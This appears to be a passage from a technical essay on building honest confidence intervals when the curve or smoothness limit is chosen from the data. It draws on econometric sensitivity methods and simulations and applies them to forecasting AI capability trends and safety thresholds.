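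The calculation requires the exact selection rule. If the evaluator had also looked at a plot, or would have tried a cubic after a disappointing test, the cutoff of 1.96 would no longer describe which samples led to the quadratic. Kuchibhotla and colleagues raise this objection, and add that the conditional methods rely heavily on the assumed error distribution and probably perform poorly if the model is wrong. Conditional methods therefore suit an evaluator who has written down one rule and followed it, and K is safer for anyone else. An evaluator could also choose the curve on one half of the data and compute the interval on the other, but with a dozen scores, that leaves only six for each step, which is very few.

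### The best-fitting line is not the trend

Intervals based on K and intervals from the conditional methods above both cover the projection target. If the evaluator chooses a line, the target is the line that would fit best if the scores had no noise. If the trend bends, that line is still well defined and the interval is still valid for it, but the interval does not account for the distance between the line and the trend.

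The twelve-score example from the previous section, in which the trend stops being linear a year before the last score, shows how large that distance can be.

| Two years after the last score | Doublings above the original line |
| --- | --- |
| Best-fitting line (projection target of a line) | 0.5 |
| Best-fitting quadratic (projection target of a quadratic) | 2.0 |
| True trend | 4.5 |

With K = 2.23, the interval around a fitted line extends 1.6 doublings each way. If the evaluator always fits a line, the interval contains the best-fitting line's value in more than 95% of samples. It contains the true trend's value in about one of every 4,000 samples.

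An evaluator who instead chooses between the line and the quadratic with a 5% test picks the quadratic only about 8% of the time. The quadratic's interval is about four times as wide as the line's and often contains the true value. The procedure still covers the true trend in at most about 8% of samples, though it covers the projection target in at least 95%. Estimating the noise from the scatter around the line, as Bachoc, Preinerstorfer and Steinberger do, barely changes this, because the bend increases the noise estimate by only about 2%.

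Bachoc, Leeb and Pötscher (2014), in *Valid confidence intervals for post-model-selection predictors*, extended K from coefficients to the chosen model's value at a new point. They warn against reading the result as an interval that should contain the next observation. The projection target is worth covering if the new point is drawn from the same points as the data, because it is then the best prediction available from the chosen model. If the new point instead comes from the same distribution as the old ones, a closely related target is best, and their intervals also cover that target in large samples for a broad class of selection rules. A date two years after the last score meets neither condition.

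They also consider an analyst who believes that the largest model on the list is correct. That analyst should usually want the largest model's value, since it predicts better, but an interval built with K isn't guaranteed to cover that value after a smaller model has been chosen. An evaluator who trusts the quadratic should therefore report the quadratic's interval whatever the test finds, which in the example is about 5.7 doublings each way.

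The projection target can be enough to describe the past. "The best-fitting constant doubling time since 2023" is a meaningful summary even if growth was never quite constant, because the slope of the fitted line is a weighted average of the growth over the period. But the line also depends on when systems came out, so it changes if developers release more of them late in the period, even if the trend stays the same. Two evaluators who choose different curves are also estimating different quantities, so their intervals can disagree without either being wrong.

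An interval around the fitted line isn't enough for a forecast or a safety threshold. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards at a level three doublings above the original line's two-year value. The upper end of the interval is, on average, only 2.1 doublings above that value, so it seems the threshold won't be reached within two years. But by then the true trend will be 1.5 doublings above the threshold.

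### Which smoothness choices fit the framework

A finite list of polynomials or splines (curves made of polynomial pieces joined at fixed dates) qualifies, because each curve is a weighted sum of known columns. The evaluator must write down the degrees and joining dates before looking at the scores. An S-curve is not such a sum, but Bachoc, Preinerstorfer and Steinberger's general theory can handle nonlinear curves if the estimation error behaves approximately like a sum of independent terms. That condition is hard to believe for an S-curve fitted to early data, because the estimated ceiling is unstable, as METR warned.

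Calculating K requires a record of the candidate models, but not of how one was chosen. Kuchibhotla and colleagues state explicitly that an analyst may not enlarge the list of candidates after looking at the data. This is a serious restriction in AI, since some of the most useful curve shapes come from recent events. Reasoning models only appeared in late 2024, so an evaluator who fixed a list in 2023 could hardly have included Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

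An evaluator who changes the smoothness bound M changes the allowance for bias around the same target, the true trend, so M doesn't fit a framework in which each submodel has its own coefficients. But Kuchibhotla and colleagues also prove that a set of intervals stays valid at the 95% level under every possible way of choosing among them if and only if, at least 95% of the time, they all contain their targets. To prove the "only if" part, they consider an analyst who picks an interval that misses its target whenever there is one. The proof doesn't depend on regression, so the result also applies to intervals indexed by M.

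Suppose an evaluator fits one line, computes bias-aware intervals for every M from 0 to 4, and may report any of them. The intervals have the same centre and widen as M grows, so they all contain the true value only when the narrowest one, for M = 0, does. A free choice of M therefore guarantees no more coverage than assuming a straight line from the start.

K is still useful once M is fixed on other grounds. The true trend differs from the projection target by at most the worst-case bias, and the estimate differs from the projection target by at most K standard errors in 95% of samples. Adding these two bounds gives an interval for the true trend that allows a free choice among the listed curves. In the twelve-score example with M = 1, the half-width for a fitted line is about 6.9 doublings, of which 5.3 come from the bias that M permits. Using 2.23 standard errors instead of 1.96, to allow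 for the choice between a line and a quadratic, adds only about 0.2.

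## Bounds whose smoothness limit is tied to past data

An interval built with K still has to allow for the trend to bend, so the evaluator needs a smoothness limit. One option is to assume that the trend will bend no more in the future than it did in the past, or no more than some multiple of that. In a problem close to forecasting, econometricians have worked out how to use such an assumption without losing coverage.

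Suppose an economist wants to measure how a law affected the murder rate in a state whose neighbour didn't pass it. The economist compares how the murder rate changed in the two states and attributes the difference to the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the gap between the two murder rates would have stayed the same without the law, an assumption called parallel trends. But the gap may already have been drifting. After the law takes effect, the economist observes only the sum of the drift and the law's effect. To separate them, the economist has to forecast the gap from its values before the law, much as an evaluator forecasts a capability trend.

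### Limits taken from past variation

Many economists test whether the gap drifted before the law and, if they find no significant drift, assume that it would have stayed constant afterwards. This has the same weakness as assuming that a dozen AI scores follow a straight line because no bend is significant. Manski and Pepper (2018), in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, allowed for drift instead. They studied American gun-carrying laws, including one that Virginia passed in 1989, with Maryland as a comparison. They used the largest drift before the law to decide how much to allow after it. For example, if the gap in murder rates had never moved by more than one per 100,000 people before the law, an economist following this approach would accept that drift alone could explain any smaller estimated effect.

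Manski and Pepper found "no simple answers", and under some of their assumptions the data didn't show whether the laws raised or lowered crime. They had crime figures for the whole population, so they took the past drift as known and didn't compute confidence intervals. An evaluator with noisy AI scores can't do the same, because much of the apparent past drift may be noise.

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, added the missing intervals. They state their smoothness restrictions in terms of second differences. If f(t) is the trend's value in quarter t, its second difference is

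[f(t + 1) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − 1)],

which is the change in growth from one quarter to the next. They consider two ways of limiting it:

- **Fixed limit:** every second difference, past and future, is at most M in size, and the analyst chooses M in advance.
- **Relative limit:** every future second difference is at most M̄ (M-bar) times the largest past one, and the analyst chooses the multiple M̄ in advance.

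They also have a version of the relative limit for the drift itself, which formalizes Manski and Pepper's approach. They suggest M̄ = 1 as a natural benchmark for that version when the past and future periods are about equally long.

The fixed limit is the quarterly counterpart of the smoothness bound used so far. Suppose the evaluator knows the trend exactly up to the last quarter and forecasts by repeating that quarter's growth. Actual growth can differ from the forecast by at most M in the next quarter, 2M in the one after, and hM in quarter h. These differences add up, so after h quarters the trend can be at most M × h(h + 1)/2 away from the forecast. With M = 0.3 doublings per quarter squared, that is ±3 doublings after four quarters, a factor of 8 in either direction, and ±10.8 doublings after eight.

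This limit is loose because 0.3 in annual units is 4.8 doublings per year squared, about five times the 0.9 implied by METR's two doubling times. With M = 0.06, or about 1 doubling per year squared, the drift is at most 0.6 doublings after four quarters and 2.2 after eight.

### Why the relative limit can keep its coverage

The evaluator can use the relative limit without knowing which past quarter had the largest second difference or how large it really was, because Rambachan and Roth split the assumption into cases. Each past quarter has two cases, one where its second difference is positive and one where it is negative. In both, future second differences are assumed to be at most M̄ times the size of that quarter's second difference. Within a case, the assumption is a set of linear inequalities between past and future values, and Rambachan and Roth have a method for computing a valid 95%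 interval. The final interval is the union of the intervals for all the cases.

If the relative limit holds, the true trend satisfies at least one case, the one for the quarter whose true second difference was the largest. That case's interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, so the union, which includes that interval, does too. The evaluator doesn't need to identify the true case or adjust for the number of cases, because adding intervals to a union can't lower its coverage. A union of published AI forecasts, discussed in a later section, relies on the same logic, but it is valid only if at least one of the forecasts' own intervals is valid.

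Within each case, the evaluator treats the past second difference as an unknown measured with error. A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose an evaluator has three quarterly values, each with a noise standard deviation of only 0.1 doublings, far more precise than the scores in earlier examples. Growth was 0.3 doublings higher in the second interval than in the first. The evaluator sets M̄ = 1 and forecasts four quarters ahead.

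1. Three values give one second difference, d, so there are two cases. If d is positive, the future value lies between 10d below and 10d above the straight-line forecast.
2. The upper end of that range is a weighted sum of the three values, with a standard error of 3.0 doublings. The lower end has a standard error of about 2.0. Allowing 1.96 standard errors at each end gives an interval from 6.8 doublings below the line to 8.9 above it.
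3. If d is negative, the same calculation gives an interval from 2.9 below the line to 0.8 above.
4. The second interval lies inside the first, so the union runs from 6.8 below to 8.9 above.

Rambachan and Roth use a more refined test than 1.96 standard errors at each end, but it allows for the same estimation error.

### Plugging in the largest past bend

An evaluator might instead treat the estimated second difference of 0.3 as the true limit and compute the usual bias-aware interval. This plug-in interval is ± 4.1 doublings, of which 3 come from the bending that limit allows and the rest from noise in the straight-line forecast. If the true second difference is 0.3 and growth keeps rising by 0.3 doublings every quarter, the interval contains the true value only about 64% of the time, not 95%, even though the trend satisfies the relative limit with M̄ = 1.

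The estimated second difference has a standard error of 0.245, so it is often far from 0.3. In about 24% of samples, it is less than half the true size, so the evaluator allows less than 1.5 doublings of drift instead of 3. In about 11% of samples, it is more than double the true size, so the evaluator allows more than 6.

With more past quarters, the estimated limit is more often too high, because noise usually inflates the largest of many estimates. Twelve quarterly scores give ten second differences. With a noise standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, as in the earlier twelve-score example, the largest of the ten is typically about 2.5 even if the true trend is straight. Using that as the limit allows ± 25 doublings of drift after four quarters, which makes the forecast useless. So an evaluator can't assume that a plugged-in limit is always too cautious or always too optimistic.

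### What the relative limit assumes

The impossibility results described earlier don't rule out Rambachan and Roth's approach, because those results require a convex class of curves, and the curves that satisfy the relative limit don't form one. For example, two trends that satisfy the limit can bend by equal amounts in opposite directions in the past and both bend upward in the future. Their average is straight in the past but bends in the future, which violates the limit.

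Under the relative limit, a trend that has been exactly straight must stay straight, whatever the value of M̄. The limit therefore excludes the pair of curves that caused the most trouble for forecasts, which were identical and straight up to the last score and then bent in opposite directions. The limit is a strong assumption about AI progress, because progress can speed up without warning in the earlier scores.

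Even with this assumption, an honest interval can't be short when the scores are noisy. The straight line and the bent curve in the twelve-score example both satisfy the relative limit with M̄ = 1, so the earlier argument still applies. An honest interval must often be at least 4.5 doublings long even when the trend is straight. A smooth past can justify a much narrower interval only if the data are precise enough to show that it was smooth.

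Policy studies often have that precision. Each period's gap is typically an average over many people or firms, so economists can estimate its standard error well. Rambachan and Roth's guarantee relies on this because it treats the estimates as normally distributed with a known or well-estimated covariance. An AI evaluator with only one score per quarter has the same difficulty estimating the noise as estimating K.

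Spruk (2026), in *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit*, developed intervals for series with only a few past periods. The method compares one place affected by a policy with a weighted average of unaffected places. Spruk chooses the weights on an early block of past periods and estimates the noise on a later one. The interval's half-width is the full worst-case bias plus the standard error times a multiplier from Student's t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the noise estimate. With four degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.78, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution.

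That guarantee requires the noise to be independent over time. In one of Spruk's simulations, the interval's coverage was 97% with independent noise and 91% when each period's noise had a correlation of 0.5 with the previous period's. The noise in AI trends may not be independent.

### Choosing the multiple, or avoiding it

The analyst still has to choose M̄, and Ban, Kédagni and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Pre-Trends to Bounds* that it is unclear how to do so in practice. They avoid the choice by assuming that, without the policy, the gap between the groups would have stayed within the range of its past values.

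A forecaster could make the same assumption about growth rates. If growth stayed between the rates implied by METR's two doubling times, there would be 3.7 to 8.2 doublings over two years, before allowing for noise. But the faster pace in METR's October 2026 assessment would put growth well above that range. Ban and colleagues also acknowledge that if the gap was constant before the policy but not afterwards, their range shrinks to the ordinary estimate, which is then wrong.

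*(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends* (Kwon and Roth, 2024) replaces the hard limit with a probability distribution for the drift. In one version, the gap changes by a random amount each period, and the average size and spread of these changes are estimated from past data. This usually gives more informative results than a worst-case bound because it treats very large drifts as unlikely rather than allowing for them in full. However, the result depends on the assumed distribution, even when the data are more precise. Kwon and Roth warn that the estimates are reliable only with many past periods, and they recommend caution in interpreting their own example, which has nine. Similar caution applies to an evaluator with a dozen scores.

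### Testing the past before relying on it

The relative limit is based on past violations, no matter how erratic the past was. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (*In Defense of the Pre-Test*, 2026) think this is often unjustified. If two groups moved apart sharply before a policy, economists have little reason to believe that the same forces drive both groups, so they can infer little about future violations from the size of past ones.

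They propose a conditional assumption. The economist first chooses how to average the period-to-period violations of parallel trends and sets an acceptable level for that average. If the true past average is at or below that level, the economist assumes the future average is no larger than the past one. If it is above that level, the economist assumes nothing about the future.

In practice, the economist estimates the past average and compares it with the acceptable level. If the estimate is too high, the analysis stops and the economist reports no interval. Otherwise, the interval is

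estimate ± (κ × estimated past average + allowance for sampling error),

where κ is a known number that depends on how many periods follow the policy and how the economist averages the violations. The sampling allowance covers the error in the estimated past average as well as the error in the estimated effect, so this is not a simple plug-in.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw prove that, in large samples, these intervals have at least 95% coverage among the samples that pass the test. They assume that the true past average is below the acceptable level by clearly more than the sampling error. Almost every sample then passes, so looking only at those that pass changes very little. Selection matters more with the conventional tests in the previous section, where ordinary intervals lost coverage among the samples that passed. Those tests check whether the violation is exactly zero, and small violations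 pass or fail largely by chance.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw used simulations to test what happens when the assumptions fail, with 100 observations per group in each period. After a pass, the intervals had the right coverage when the true past average was below the acceptable level. When it was above that level, some samples still passed by chance, and their coverage was far too low because the simulated future violations were ten times as large as the past ones. Mikhaeil and Harshaw expect the margin to be large enough in most real studies because they expect economists to choose fairly generous acceptable levels.

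They applied the test to a pilot programme in Vietnam that abolished district councils. Two outcomes, educational and cultural programmes and access to tap water, passed, and the intervals for both effects included zero. A third, the presence of agricultural support centres, failed because the groups had been diverging strongly before the programme, so they reported no effect estimate for it. An AI evaluator could likewise decline to publish a forecast when the past trend has been too irregular.

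But the test needs precise measurements in each period, and adding more periods doesn't make up for noisy measurements. Suppose an evaluator applies it to second differences and sets the acceptable level at 0.3 doublings per quarter squared. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, the estimated second differences of even a straight trend have an average magnitude of about 1.2, so the evaluator would nearly always reject a trend that should pass. If the evaluator raised the level to 2, the trend would pass, but the evaluator would then be assuming that the past is a good guide even when growth changes by 2 doublings per quarter from one quarter to the next.

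### A smooth average can hide uneven parts

A pooled series can look much smoother than the series that make it up. Arora and Chand (2026), in *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences*, give an example from the American shale boom. They compared house prices in counties where oil and gas production rose sharply with prices in counties that produced very little. Pooling all the boom counties, they estimated that the boom raised prices by 6.7 log points, or about 7%.

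They then checked this result using Rambachan and Roth's relative limit on drift. With M̄ = 1, the interval was 1.0 to 13.3 log points, and it didn't include zero until M̄ reached 1.2. The effect therefore appeared to hold even if drift after the boom was somewhat larger than any seen before it.

Arora and Chand found larger drifts when they grouped the counties by the year their boom began. In some of the later groups, the boom coincided with the housing bubble of the mid-2000s, and prices had already diverged from those in the comparison counties by as much as 11 log points. These groups were a minority and drifted at different times, so their drifts largely cancelled out in the pooled series, where the largest deviation before the boom was under 1 log point. The limit on future drift was far too tight because it was a multiple of past drift in the pooled series.

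In the three groups whose past data were nearly flat, the estimated effect was −0.2 log points, with an interval of −5.9 to 5.5 that allows for about 3 log points of drift. Arora and Chand chose these groups using the same data, so they also computed an interval that corrects for the selection. That interval, −7.3 to 6.3, still includes zero and excludes the pooled estimate.

This doesn't prove that the boom had no effect in the other counties, where prices may really have responded more strongly. Arora and Chand calculate that their interpretation would be wrong if this stronger response explained more than about half of the 6.9-point difference between the two estimates. The pooled analysis did not reveal this question.

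The fixed limit avoided this false confidence. Its interval for the pooled series included zero once M reached about 0.001, a fifth of the largest second difference in the pooled past. Arora and Chand count this as a failure too, because the interval was too wide to distinguish no effect from the full 6.7 points. But for someone deciding whether to rely on the estimate, a wide interval is a much less serious failure than a narrow one that misses the true effect.

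Their objection is to the assumption behind the relative limit and does not affect the union proof. The union has 95% coverage if future drift stays within the chosen multiple of past drift, but in a pooled series that condition can fail without visible warning.

AI capability indices are open to the same problem. Suppose an index averages two skills. The growth rate of the first rises by 0.3 doublings per quarter every quarter, and that of the second falls by the same amount. The index is then a straight line, so the relative limit allows no future bending. If the second skill's growth rate stops falling, the index bends upward by 0.15 doublings per quarter squared, and after four quarters it is 1.5 doublings above the straight-line forecast. An evaluator who looked at the two skills separately would have seen second differences of magnitude 0.3 in both.

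### Reporting a breakdown value

Rambachan and Roth recommend showing how a conclusion changes as M or M̄ increases. The breakdown value is the smallest M or M̄ at which the conclusion no longer holds. In the shale study, the breakdown value of M̄ for a positive pooled effect was 1.2. An analyst can report this number without claiming to know the right limit, and readers can compare it with the limits they find plausible.

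Spruk calculated breakdown values for three well-known studies. A breakdown value is the smallest limit on bending at which the interval includes zero. For scale, Spruk also estimated how much the same kind of series bent in places the policy hadn't affected.

| Study | Breakdown value | Unaffected places that bent more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German reunification and West German GDP per person | 72.5 dollars per year squared | 0 of 16 |
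| Terrorism and Basque GDP per person | 3.3 dollars per year squared | 6 of 16 |
| California's 1988 tobacco law and cigarette sales per person | 0.017 packs per year squared | 34 of 38 |

The German result seems solid and the Californian one very fragile, although conventional intervals that ignored drift excluded zero in both studies. But even the German result depends partly on the data for 1990. Germany's monetary union took place in July of that year, before reunification, and may already have affected the West German economy. When Spruk left out that year, the breakdown value fell to 33.8, and one of the 16 comparison countries bent more than that.

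M can also be set from the comparison places. Spruk tested this in simulations by taking M from the comparison series that bent most sharply. When the affected place's series bent by an amount typical of the others, the intervals had 99% coverage, compared with 77% when Spruk ignored bending. When it bent more than any of the others, coverage was 80% with the borrowed M and 23% without it. Borrowing M from other AI benchmarks would carry the same risk of low coverage, since people often want a forecast for the capability they suspect is accelerating fastest.

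In forecasting, the conclusion might be that AI systems won't reach some capability threshold within a year. If the threshold in the three-quarter example is 3 doublings above the straight-line forecast, this conclusion breaks down at M of about 0.2 doublings per quarter squared with the fixed limit, and at M̄ of about 0.24 with the relative limit. The evaluator could report that the conclusion holds only if future bending stays below about a quarter of the largest past bend, which would reassure few readers.

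Reporting a breakdown value is safer than letting the evaluator pick any M after seeing the scores. Suppose a reader correctly decides beforehand that M is at most 0.15. If the trend will cross the threshold, the breakdown value will exceed 0.15 in at most 5% of samples, because that happens only when the 95% interval for M = 0.15 misses the true value. The reader can therefore accept the conclusion whenever the breakdown value is above 0.15 and keep the error rate at or below 5%. This guarantee does not hold for a reader who chooses 0.15 only after seeing how straight the scores look.

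## How much coverage is lost in simulations and worked calculations

Choosing the smoothness from the data can reduce coverage, and by how much depends mostly on where the target lies. For a point inside the data, with a well-chosen amount of smoothing, a nominal 95% interval that ignores bias still has about 92% coverage, but for a forecast, coverage can fall to 20% or less.

### Ignoring bias inside the data

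When an evaluator fits a line in a window around one observed date, the worst-case bias at the best window is half a standard error. Armstrong and Kolesár calculate that an interval of ±1.96 standard errors, not widened for this bias, has 92.1% coverage in the worst case.

Coverage falls quickly if the window is too wide. Bias grows with the square of the window's width, while the standard error shrinks with its square root, so the ratio of bias to standard error grows with the width to the power 2.5. A window 50% wider than the best one raises this ratio from 0.5 to 1.38 and cuts coverage to 71.9%. By the same formula, a window twice as wide as the best one cuts coverage to about 19%.

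Published studies may use windows that are much too wide. The Head Start study compared counties on either side of a poverty cutoff, using windows of 9, 18 and 36 percentage points. Armstrong and Kolesár found that these would be the best windows only if M were 0.040, 0.0074 and 0.0014, respectively. Their rule of thumb, which takes M from a polynomial fitted to all the data, gave an M of about 0.30 and a best window of 4 points. If M were 0.30, the worst-case bias in even the 9-point window would be about 3.7 standard errors, and an interval calculated without allowing for that bias could have coverage as low as 4%.

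A common remedy is robust bias correction, developed by Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik. The analyst estimates the bias, subtracts it, and widens the interval to allow for error in the bias estimate. Armstrong and Kolesár calculate that this gives nearly 95% coverage at the best window and at least 93% at a window 50% wider, if M limits the curve's bending everywhere. The intervals are about 30% longer than bias-aware ones. The analyst still has to find a suitable window, and the best one depends on M.

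### Letting the data set the window

Armstrong and Kolesár also ran simulations in which the analyst doesn't know the best window. Each sample had 500 observations, spread at random between −1 and 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. They estimated the curve's value at zero. They used three curve shapes, each with a true M of 2 and then of 6, and drew 50,000 samples for each of the six designs.

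| How the analyst builds the 95% interval | Coverage when true M = 2 | Coverage when true M = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias-aware, assuming M = 2 | 95% | 75–78% |
| Bias-aware, assuming M = 6 | 97% | 95% |
| Bias-aware, M from the rule of thumb | 94–96% | 94–96% |
| Ignoring bias, window from a standard rule of thumb | 74–77% | 53–77% |
| Robust bias correction, software's default windows | 56–76% | 0.1–10% |

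Setting M to a third of its correct value reduced coverage by about 20 percentage points, while setting it to three times the correct value made the intervals about 25% longer.

The default version of robust bias correction did worst because its windows were far too wide. They averaged between 0.62 and 0.77, while the best windows were 0.36 for M = 2 and 0.23 for M = 6. The software estimates the best window for the curvature at the target point. When that curvature is small, the estimated window is very wide, even if the curve bends sharply nearby. The same method had 94% to 95% coverage with windows based on the correct M, so the problem was the automatic choice of smoothness rather than the bias correction.

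The rule of thumb also chooses its smoothness from the data, but its intervals kept their coverage. Its windows were on average narrower than the best ones in all six designs, which means it tended to overstate M. Its intervals were 8% to 29% longer than they would have been if M were known. Armstrong and Kolesár also simulated unevenly spread observations, noise that changed along the curve, and skewed noise. Coverage was at least 92.5% in almost every case, with a low of around 90% under skewed noise.

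This is good evidence for the rule in problems like these, but not for every curve. A bend too narrow for the polynomial to follow would make the estimated M too small, and the impossibility theorems described earlier guarantee that some such curves exist. The simulations also had 500 observations on both sides of the target, while an evaluator with a dozen scores and a target two years ahead has a much harder problem.

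### A line or a quadratic

One forecasting example can be worked out almost entirely by hand. Suppose an evaluator has many evenly spaced scores at dates x from −1 to 1, with independent normal noise of known size, and the true trend is quadratic. The evaluator fits a quadratic, keeps the squared term if its t-statistic exceeds 1.96 in absolute value, and otherwise refits a line. The evaluator then forecasts the trend at x = 2, which is half a data window after the last score, or 18 months if the scores covered three years.

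We write the trend as a + bx + c(x² − 1/3). Subtracting 1/3, the average of x² over the dates, makes the three terms uncorrelated. The estimates of a and b are then the same in both models, and their errors are independent of the error in c. Let s be the noise standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores.

1. The standard errors of a, b and c are s, 1.73s and 3.35s. The last two come from dividing s by the square roots of 1/3 and 4/45, which are the averages of x² and (x² − 1/3)².
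2. The line's forecast is a + 2b. Its standard error is √(1 + 4 × 3) × s, or 3.61s.
3. The quadratic's forecast adds c × (4 − 1/3), or 3.67c. This raises the standard error to √(13 + 3.67² × 11.25) × s, or 12.8s, about 3.6 times the line's.
4. If the true c is one standard error, or 3.35s, the line's forecast is off by 3.67 × 3.35s, or 12.3s. That is 3.41 of the line's own standard errors.

A bend of one standard error is hard to detect, so the evaluator keeps the line in 83% of samples. The line's interval then contains the true value only if noise offsets at least 3.41 − 1.96 = 1.45 standard errors of the bias, which happens about 7% of the time. In the other 17% of samples, the evaluator uses the quadratic, whose interval contains the true value 84% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.83 × 0.07 + 0.17 × 0.84, or about 20%.

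| True curvature, in standard errors | Line kept | Coverage when the line is kept | Coverage when the quadratic is used | Overall coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 26% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 84% | 20% |
| 2 | 48% | about 0% | 95% | 49% |
| 3 | 15% | about 0% | 97% | 83% |

Coverage is lowest, at just under 20%, when the bend is about 1.1 standard errors. Much smaller bends lower coverage only slightly, and the test usually detects much larger ones.

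If the trend is straight, the procedure has 92% coverage, which looks acceptable. An evaluator who checked the procedure only on simulated straight lines would miss the problem.

More data can make coverage worse. Quadrupling the number of scores halves the standard error of c, so a true curvature that was half a standard error is now one standard error, and coverage falls from 60% to 20%. Quadrupling the scores again raises coverage only to 49%. Coverage eventually returns to about 95% for any fixed quadratic, but at every sample size some curvature gives coverage of about 20%.

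AIC's looser cutoff of 1.41 raises the lowest coverage to about 36% but slightly lowers coverage for a straight trend, to 91%.

Bends of this size are plausible for AI capabilities. With the twelve quarterly scores used earlier, one standard error of curvature means the slope changes by about 0.5 doublings per year each year. METR's two doubling times imply a yearly change of 0.9.

### What the repairs cost

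The evaluator could widen the intervals using K, a multiplier of about 2.2 here that allows for any choice between the two models. When the true curvature is one standard error, this raises the line's coverage of the true trend from 7% to about 12%, and the whole procedure's coverage from 20% to about 25%. Most of the lost coverage comes from the line's bias, which K does not account for.

Two other corrections restore 95% coverage in this example. The table lists each interval's half-width, in standard errors of the line's forecast, and its coverage when the true curvature is one standard error.

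| Interval | Half-width | Coverage of the true trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line, usual multiplier | 1.96 | 7% |
| Line, using K | 2.2 | 12% |
| Line, bias-aware, curvature limited to 1 standard error | 5.1 | 95% |
| Quadratic, whatever the test finds | 7.0 | 95% |

The bias-aware half-width is the worst-case bias of 3.41 standard errors plus another 1.645 standard errors, which makes it about 2.6 times the usual half-width. It relies on the evaluator having set the curvature limit before seeing the scores. If the true curvature were 1.5 standard errors, coverage would be about 48%, and at 2 standard errors it would be about 4%.

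An evaluator unsure of that limit on curvature may do better with the quadratic. Its interval has a half-width of 1.96 × 3.55, or about 7.0, however large the curvature is. The bias-aware interval around the line is wider than the quadratic's once the limit exceeds about 1.6 standard errors. But the quadratic's interval is valid only because the example assumes a quadratic trend. It does not account for a bend that begins near the end of the data or after it.

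The evaluator could also add only a quarter of the estimated curvature term to the line's forecast. With the same limit of one standard error, the honest half-width falls from 5.1 to about 4.7. Even a better-chosen estimator can't shorten the interval much, because the scores contain little information about the curvature.

### Intervals after a passed test in published studies

Economists make a similar choice when they report an ordinary confidence interval after a test finds no drift before a policy took effect. In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth (2022) measured how this affects coverage in realistic conditions. He searched three leading economics journals for papers from 2014 to mid-2018 that plotted estimates before and after a policy. He found 70, of which 12 had usable data and met his other criteria.

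For each paper, Roth kept the original numbers of periods and the estimated noise, and added a straight-line drift just large enough for the test to detect half the time. A sample passed if none of the pre-policy estimates was individually significant. He then calculated how often the 95% interval contained the true average effect.

Across the 12 papers, coverage ranged from 24% to 91% over all samples and from 13% to 91% among samples that passed the test. In nine papers, coverage was lower among the samples that passed than over all samples. It was higher in two papers and the same in one. In one paper, coverage was 51% over all samples but 25% among those that passed. Without drift, the samples that passed had at least 95% coverage.

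A simple case shows why the test offers so little protection. Suppose a study has one estimate from before the policy and one from after, equally precise and measured against the same base period. A steady drift shifts the two estimates by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the test detects the drift half the time, the later interval also misses the true effect half the time. With several later periods the drift accumulates, so the interval for the average effect misses even more often.

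Passing can also increase the bias, because the two estimates share the noise in the base period. If the drift is upward, the early estimate tends to be negative, and it looks insignificant mainly when noise has pushed it up towards zero. The same noise tends to push the later estimate up, adding to the bias from the drift. Roth proves that passing always increases the bias when the drift goes steadily in one direction and the estimates are equally precise and equally correlated.

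The line-or-quadratic example doesn't have this extra problem, because the line's forecast is independent of the curvature test and so has the same bias whether or not the test passes. In the 12 papers Roth examined, passing the pre-trend test changed the bias of the average effect by between −25% and +48%, with a median increase of about 12%.

Requiring studies to pass the test before publication may still improve the literature as a whole, since it removes some studies with large drifts. Suppose half of all studies have a drift that the test detects half the time, and the test wrongly rejects 5% of the others. Among studies that pass, the share with drift is then about 34% instead of 50%. If the studies with drift that pass are 12% more biased than all studies with drift, the average bias across published studies still falls by about 23%. If they are 48% more biased, the average rises slightly.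 But a reader of a single published study doesn't know whether it has drift.

Roth's sample included only published papers, which may overrepresent studies whose tests were too weak to find drift. He also assumed a straight-line drift for his main results. He notes that the problem would be worse if the drift grew exponentially, because it would be small before the policy and large afterwards. A forecaster who tests early AI scores for acceleration could face the same problem. Mikhaeil and Harshaw, who defend a different form of testing, agree that the conventional tests have these weaknesses.

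### Good coverage on average along the curve

Some methods that choose the smoothness from the data keep close to 95% coverage, though in a weaker sense. The best-known example is the smoothing spline, a flexible curve that balances closeness to the data against total bending. A number λ controls the balance, and a larger λ gives a straighter curve. Analysts often choose λ by cross-validation on the same data they use to fit the curve.

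In 1983, Wahba proposed intervals for these curves based on a Bayesian interpretation, which assumes before seeing any data that the curve's slope changes randomly over time. The smoothing spline is then the average of the curves that remain plausible after we see the data, and the spread of those curves gives an interval at each date. Gu and Wahba report that in Wahba's simulation, about 95% of the intervals at the observed points contained the true curve, even though λ was chosen from the same data.

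This is because the intervals include some allowance for bias. The spread of plausible curves reflects both noise in the data and uncertainty about bends that the smoothing may have removed. Wahba conjectured that the average squared spread would be close to the spline's average squared error, which includes bias as well as noise. Nychka proved a large-sample version of this in *The Average Posterior Variance of a Smoothing Spline and a Consistent Estimate*.

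At a randomly chosen observed date, the error combines noise with a bias that varies from date to date. As long as the squared bias is a modest part of the average squared error, an interval based on that average contains the true value about 95% of the time, even if the true curve doesn't look like one drawn from the Bayesian model.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, which concern coverage at a chosen point or over the whole curve. Average coverage of 95% over 20 dates can mean 100% coverage at 19 of them and none at the twentieth. Gu and Wahba say that their intervals tend to have too little coverage where the curve has sharp peaks or kinks and too much where it is smooth. The intervals are therefore least reliable for an evaluator who wants to know whether progress has just sped up, because a speed-up may appear as a kink.

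*Coverage Properties of Confidence Intervals for Generalized Additive Model Components* examined intervals of this kind in models that add several smooth curves together. In its simulations, average coverage was close to the stated level except when the true curve was nearly a straight line. The supporting theory, which extends Nychka's earlier argument about single curves, requires the analyst to avoid heavy oversmoothing, and oversmoothing is more likely when the true curve is nearly straight. The exception matters for AI trends because steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

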